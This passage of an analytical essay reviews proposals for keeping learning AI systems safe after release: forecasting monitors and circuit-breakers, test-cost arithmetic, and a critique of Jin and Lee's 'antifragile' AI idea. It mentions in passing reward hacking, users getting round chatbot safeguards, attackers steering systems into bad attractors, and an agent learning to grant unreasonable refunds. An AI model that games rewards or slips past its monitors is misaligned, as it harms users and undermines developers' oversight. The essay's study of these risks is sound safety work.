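The same runs supply training data for a second model, the monitor, which learns to forecast a system's future profile from its current state and coming interactions. After release, the monitor would warn developers early enough to intervene when it forecasts problems in a copy. It should also report how uncertain its forecasts are and flag any copy that is becoming harder to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early, small-scale success in which a statistical model predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context.

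Forecasting may be more than a regulator needs for a narrow medical device. Earlier authors proposed running standard tests on such devices while they learn, which is practical if the task is well defined and there are few copies of the device. Forecasting matters more for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user.

### Chaos, attractors and the bill

Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that two obstacles could defeat the plan. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. If a gap between two copies starts at size δ and grows by a factor g with each update, its size after n updates is

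δ · gⁿ

With g = 1.1, a gap of 0.001 grows to 1 after about 72 updates. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would delay this by only 24 updates. So even an excellent monitor could make useful forecasts only a limited number of updates ahead.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, stable patterns of behaviour towards which it drifts from different starting points. In the ECMO model, for example, a group of patients that starts with a predicted survival of 9% ends at 0%, while a similar group that starts at 11% keeps receiving treatment, so its prediction can recover. An evaluator who tested only groups above 10% would never discover the fall to 0%. Testing can reveal a bad attractor in a single run, but cannot prove that there is none, however many runs go well. An attacker can also search for inputs that push a system into a bad attractor.

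Developers could design systems to avoid these obstacles. If an update rule shrinks the differences between copies of a system (g below 1), copies with the same experience converge and long forecasts become possible. Gated adaptation stops a system from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable. A circuit-breaker pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is voluntary for now and nobody knows whether general-purpose systems can be made predictable enough. To find out, they recommend starting with today's systems, whose memory features already change their behaviour.

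The cost depends mainly on how rare a failure the evaluators want to rule out. If a fraction p of runs ends badly, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 runs without a failure. With 20 pauses in each run and 500 test questions at each pause, they would have to collect and grade 30 million answers, in addition to simulating the use. Redesigning the update rule could require a new set of runs. Large AI companies could afford this. A small maker of medical software probably could not, and would do better to release a few versions a year and test each one.

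The sandbox also tests a system only on the kinds of experience its builders put into it. Simulated users can show how the system drifts over months of ordinary work, which a test at release cannot do. But a pandemic that nobody thought to simulate would still be new to the system, the monitor and the evaluators all at the same time.

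## The proposal that AI systems should gain from shocks

Tests before release cover only the events somebody thought to include. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that a system's safety should therefore keep improving after release, through controlled exposure to rare events. They take the idea from the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb, who coined "antifragile" for things that get better through shocks.

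### A glass, a rock and an oil option

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Taleb's *Antifragile* gives simple examples. A glass is fragile, so it does best when nobody disturbs it. A rock is robust, and disturbance makes little difference to it. The Hydra of Greek myth is antifragile because it grows more heads when a hero attacks it.

A financial option is antifragile too. Suppose oil costs $10 and someone pays $1 for the right to buy it at $10 next year. If the price stays the same, the buyer loses the $1. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $5, the buyer makes $4 or loses $1, an average gain of $1.50. With swings of $8, the average gain is $3. Larger swings help the buyer because the loss can never exceed $1, while the gain has no limit.

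Safety-critical systems usually have the opposite pattern of gains and losses. A driverless taxi company earns its ordinary fares on a quiet day, but on a bad day one of its cars can kill somebody. Jin and Lee's proposal therefore depends on keeping the harm from each shock small without losing what the system can learn from it.

They use "resilient" more narrowly than many engineers do. In their terms, a robust system performs steadily under known or bounded disturbances, a resilient one returns to its earlier state after a shock, and an antifragile one can handle more after a shock than it could before. They treat robustness as the safety net that makes experiments feasible, and accept that it may be enough in stable surroundings.

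Jin and Lee also argue that systems lose abilities when nothing challenges them, as muscles weaken without use. The comparison does not fit a frozen model, whose weights stay the same however long it goes unchallenged, although its training data may become outdated. It fits better for a network that keeps training on a narrow task, because the network can lose its other abilities.

### Sandboxes, outside testers and small releases

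Most of the practical programme is work for the people who develop and test the system. Developers would run stress tests in simulations or isolated networks, where a failure harms nobody, and include conditions outside the known range. If a test had to take place in the real world, they would start with a small group of users. They would also study near misses, invite outside teams to attack the system, repeat old tests at set intervals and keep adding new attacks to their benchmarks. Jin and Lee suggest a shared register of AI failures, modelled on the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities. Developers would get a short time to repair each fault before attackers could read about it.

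Engineers already do much of this. Cursor's engineers treat reward hacks as bug reports, and Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft practise chaos engineering, which means injecting faults into their own systems to see what happens. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) presents ChaosEater, a program that uses language models to run the whole cycle. It specifies how the system should behave, injects a fault, monitors the response and reconfigures the system until it behaves as specified. The resulting system is resilient to "the assumed faults", but not necessarily to faults nobody anticipated.

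Jin and Lee want each failure to lead to a repair and also prepare the system for different failures, so that new vulnerabilities appear less often. The claim that one failure can prepare a system for different ones is the part of the proposal that most needs evidence.

### A robot in an oil spill

An early demonstration came from researchers at Ericsson. *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) describes a wheeled robot that crosses a grid of 5 by 6 squares, such as a warehouse floor, using two actions, move and turn. It skids on an unexpected oil spill and ends up off its path, where neither action works. A supervising program identifies the oil from camera images, looks up which actions are useless on it, and switches on two others, a small move and a small turn, which need finer position sensors. The robot creeps out of the spill and finishes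 its task.

On the next task, the robot steers around the spill it has already detected and easily handles a new one. It can also plan a route through oil if that is more efficient. Mujumdar and colleagues add that the program could apply the same remedy to ice or slippery sand if its stored knowledge marks these surfaces as similar.

They define robustness, resilience and antifragility in terms of plans. A plan is robust if it avoids every place where the hazard can strike, and resilient if another plan leads to the goal after the hazard has struck. A system is antifragile if, whenever it is fragile to a hazard, it eventually becomes robust or resilient to that hazard.

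The robot satisfies this definition, but its designers had built in the small moves beforehand and hidden them from the planner. A robot with all four actions available from the start would have escaped the first spill just as well. The robot therefore learned from the spill when to use an ability it already had, but it gained no new ability. Mujumdar and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is "artificial" and reply that extra actions require sensors and computing time, so it makes sense to keep them off until a hazard justifies them. That is a good reason for the design, but they concede that the robot needs outside help if the hidden actions are not enough either. An unforeseen hazard could easily put it in that position. The researchers call their work preliminary, and it illustrates the idea without measured trials.

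### The best policy and the chosen one

Jin and Lee also offer a mathematical argument that serious surprises are unavoidable. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Let V(π) be the total reward it earns on average in the real environment, and V†(π) the total it would earn in the environment as the agent perceives it. The policy π\* has the highest real value, and π† has the highest perceived value. The agent follows π†, so its shortfall is

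Δ = V(π\*) − V(π†)

Jin and Lee make three assumptions:

- The agent judges the best policy almost correctly: |V(π\*) − V†(π\*)| ≤ ε.
- It badly misjudges the policy it chooses: |V(π†) − V†(π†)| ≥ c.
- Its choice looks only slightly better to it than the best policy: V†(π†) − V†(π\*) ≤ δ.

If c is larger than δ + ε, then Δ is at least c − (δ + ε). To see why, split the difference in real value into three parts:

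V(π†) − V(π\*) = [V(π†) − V†(π†)] + [V†(π†) − V†(π\*)] + [V†(π\*) − V(π\*)]

The first bracket is either at least c or at most −c. The second lies between 0 and δ, because π† looks best to the agent. The third lies between −ε and ε. If the first bracket were at least c, the sum would be at least c − ε, which is positive, and the chosen policy would really be better than the best one. That is impossible, so the first bracket is at most −c, which means the agent has overrated its choice. The sum is therefore at most −c + δ + ε.

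Suppose c = 10, δ = 2 and ε = 1, and the best policy has a real value of 50. The agent values that policy at between 49 and 51, so it values the policy it chooses at between 49 and 53. The real value of its choice differs from the perceived value by at least 10, so it is either at least 59 or at most 43. No policy can be worth more than 50, so the agent's choice is worth at most 43, which is at least 7 less than the best policy.

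The bound is correct, but it depends mostly on the assumption about c, because an agent that greatly overrates its choice, and sees little difference between it and the best policy, has chosen badly. The bound also concerns averages, so a gap of 7 could come from a loss of 700 in one run out of 100 or from a loss of 7 in every run. Jin and Lee define a "black swan event", Taleb's term for a rare and devastating surprise, as any large gap, so their definition includes consistently mediocre performance as well as catastrophe.

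### From "can be constructed" to "inevitable"

Jin and Lee's argument that c will be large relies on *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), which they both co-wrote. It proposes that black swans can arise even in an unchanging world, because people misjudge how likely or how harmful an event is. Its example is Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. According to the paper, only investors' perception of the bank changed during that time. If this is right, a system can face a devastating surprise without any distribution shift.

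Lee and colleagues prove that in some environment with three states and two steps, distorted perception changes which policy looks best. Jin and Lee make the much stronger claim that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a misperception that makes the chosen policy "catastrophically suboptimal". As stated, this is false. If every action in an environment earns the same reward, all policies are equally good, so no misperception can make the chosen one suboptimal.

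Even where such a misperception exists, the agent need not have it. For any coastal road, someone could draw a false map that leads drivers off a cliff, but drivers will not necessarily use it. Lee and colleagues' lower bound on the misjudgement shrinks to zero as perception becomes accurate.

They also calculate how long an agent can go before it meets a black swan, assuming it can get from any state to any other in a single step. An event with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each day has a 97% chance of happening at least once in ten years. If the daily chance is one in a million, the ten-year chance is 0.4%. Jin and Lee describe such events as "almost guaranteed over long horizons", but this is true of only some rare events within a product's lifetime.

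Their argument from expert disagreement is also weak. Some researchers think advanced AI could be catastrophic and others think the danger is negligible, so at least one group must be wrong. But it doesn't follow that the mistaken group builds the system, or that its mistake leads to a disastrous choice. The history of attacks is more persuasive. Researchers thought several kinds of attack on neural networks were impractical until someone demonstrated them, and users have found ways around chatbots' safeguards within days of an update. Further surprises are therefore likely in open systems with determined attackers, which is enough to justify continued testing.

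### Regret that falls over time

Jin and Lee measure improvement by regret, which is the loss from the choices a learner made compared with the best choices in hindsight. In each period t, developers improve the system's policy within their current picture of the world, and Δₜ is the average gap over those attempts. Between periods they revise the picture itself. The regret after T periods is the running average

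R(T) = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_T)/T

A system is antifragile if R falls as T grows, and fragile if R rises. An invented example shows a weakness of this measure:

| Period | Gap | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.75 |

The average falls throughout, even though the system gets worse from the second period onward. The formula also doesn't measure shocks, so a system that improved through ordinary training without any shocks would count as antifragile.

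*Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) had proposed a stricter test. Let V now stand for the total change in the environment. Total regret must equal h(V), where h is a non-negative function that curves downwards and never exceeds V, such as ln(1 + V). In this example, regret rises only from 4.6 to 6.0 when V rises from 100 to 400. Regret still never falls as V grows, because a function that always curves downwards would eventually drop below zero if it started to fall. So even this definition describes a system that is harmed less and less by additional change, not one that gains from it.

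Unpredictable change can make the stricter test impossible to pass. Suppose a coin toss before every question decides whether the right answer is 20 or 30. Any answer is off by at least 5 on average, so regret after n questions is about 5n or more. The right answer changes by 10 about half the time, so V is also about 5n. Regret therefore grows at least in proportion to V, whatever the learner does. Jin acknowledges such theorems and replies that real changes usually have some structure to exploit, such as hidden conditions that return. But Jin also warns that assuming smooth or predictable change may rule out the surprises the theory is meant to address.

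### Measuring what nobody has imagined

Calculating regret requires knowing what the best policy would have achieved. Jin and Lee allow either the real environment or the best model the community can build as the standard of comparison. The real environment would include unimagined events, but nobody can calculate a policy's value in an environment they don't fully know. Using the model makes the calculation possible but leaves those events out.

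Suppose known faults add 3, 2 and then 1 to a system's losses in successive periods, while an undiscovered fault adds 20 every time. Average measured regret falls from 3 to 2.5 to 2. In the fourth period testers find the hidden fault, the measured gap jumps to 21, and the average rises to 6.75. The system now looks fragile because testers found the fault, and it would have looked better if its developers had stopped searching. They can correct the record by adding the hidden fault's 20 to the earlier gaps, making them 23, 22 and 21, after which the average falls again. Regret can therefore be a fair measure of past progress against dangers that are now known, but it can't show how much danger remains.

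A more useful measure would be the number of new serious faults that independent testers find with a fixed amount of effort. This matches Jin and Lee's aim of making vulnerabilities appear less often. Researchers would also need a comparison to attribute any improvement to shocks. Jin points out that one system's history cannot establish antifragility, and recommends exposing systems to different levels of stress. A fair experiment would give one copy of the system shocks and another the same amount of ordinary training, then test both on a kind of shock new to both.

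### Five agent systems at a bank

*When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) addresses only part of this proposal. The experiment, conducted at Santander AI Lab, tested five ways of organising language-model agents. The agents assessed the risks facing a bank, first from 50 clean prompts and then from 500 versions of them with contradictions, excess detail, ambiguous references or outdated figures. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

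| Design | Quality, clean prompts | Quality, stressed prompts | Extra spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.079 |
| Four specialists and a summary | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.087 |
| Optimist, pessimist and arbitrator | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.078 |
| Debate with a supervising agent | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.081 |
| Three analysts and a consensus | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.098 |

Every design lost about a third of its quality under stress, and none improved. The paper bases its more hopeful claim on the last column. The researchers knew how much stress of each kind they had put into every prompt. They also estimated the amounts that would best explain the judge's scores, and these estimates varied more than the true amounts. They interpret the extra spread as structure that a future system could learn from.

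That interpretation is doubtful. De la Chica and colleagues' statistical model explained slightly less than half of the variation in the scores, and random noise in the scores could by itself widen the estimates. The design with the largest spread also lost the most quality. The researchers say that they built no learning mechanism and that these systems are not antifragile. Their experiment does not settle whether stress can improve such systems.

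### Failures that end the experiment

Some shocks do too much damage for a system to try again. A population can gain from a disease that kills some of its members, but a single system that controls a power grid can't learn from destroying the grid. Jin notes that Taleb's theory has this limit, because enough volatility causes irreversible failures.

Jin and Lee reply that developers should rehearse such events in simulation, where failures are recoverable. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in *R2AI*, modelled on the immune system. They accept that one catastrophic AI failure could be irreversible, so they propose a "safety wind tunnel", in which simulated attackers test the system, and a rule that developers stop and rebuild from a verified version if the system leaves its safety margin. The approach is sensible for dangers that a simulator can represent, but stopping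 and rebuilding works only if someone notices the danger before the irreversible step.

The Windows on Theory blog post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that AI will improve continuously, with no single moment at which it reaches human level. Weaker systems would then probably fail in smaller ways first, which might provide warnings. But the post also predicts no pause between the arrival of expert AI scientists and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes work, so there may be little time to learn from those failures.

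### Ninety-nine small outages

A company may also learn little about large failures from small ones. In the invented taxi example, the remote agents can answer 10 requests a minute, so they would keep up with a power cut that produces 9 a minute but not with one that produces 20. The company could go through ninety-nine of the smaller outages and conclude that its procedure works.

Anyone who measured how busy the agents were could still have learned from those outages, since handling 9 requests out of a possible 10 leaves hardly any spare capacity. Learning this requires recording how close a system came to its limit as well as whether it survived. This is Woods's advice to watch for saturation, and it works when engineers know which limit to watch.

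Jin and Lee compare small shocks to vaccinations, but a vaccine protects because it resembles the disease. Some evidence suggests that software can generalise in this way. Jin (2025) reports in project slides that a pretrained network, helped by a few simple rules, detected about 85% of new kinds of attack in data from industrial control systems, without labelled examples or retraining. That is useful against unfamiliar attacks on familiar equipment. The result doesn't measure how much earlier attacks had helped, and it is little evidence of how the network would handle a different kind of event, such as an earthquake.

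A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a shock. The customer service agent that got a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund learned from a surprising event but became less safe.

### Certifying a system that keeps changing

Regulators approve a particular version of a system, but an antifragile system would keep changing. Jin acknowledges that rules and standards in safety-critical fields may forbid deliberate stress, and that nobody knows in advance how much is safe. The system needs enough stress to learn from, but not so much that it causes harm.

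Jin and Lee answer that a single certificate creates false confidence as conditions change, and they recommend regular re-verification. Sun and colleagues would require every upgrade to stay within a verified safety margin, so that a system that starts safe remains safe by induction. The induction holds only if verification is never wrong. Even a small error rate makes a mistake increasingly likely over many upgrades, just as a manufacturer that keeps retrying a test becomes more likely to pass it by chance.

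Developers can avoid much of the conflict by stressing a copy of the system in a sandbox, letting it learn there, and releasing a frozen version after tests. Regulators can then approve a fixed version, and users never use the half-trained copy. But Jin and Lee criticise such separate training rounds as reactive, and want systems to learn from shocks in near real time. That would leave less time to check whether a system had learned the right thing.
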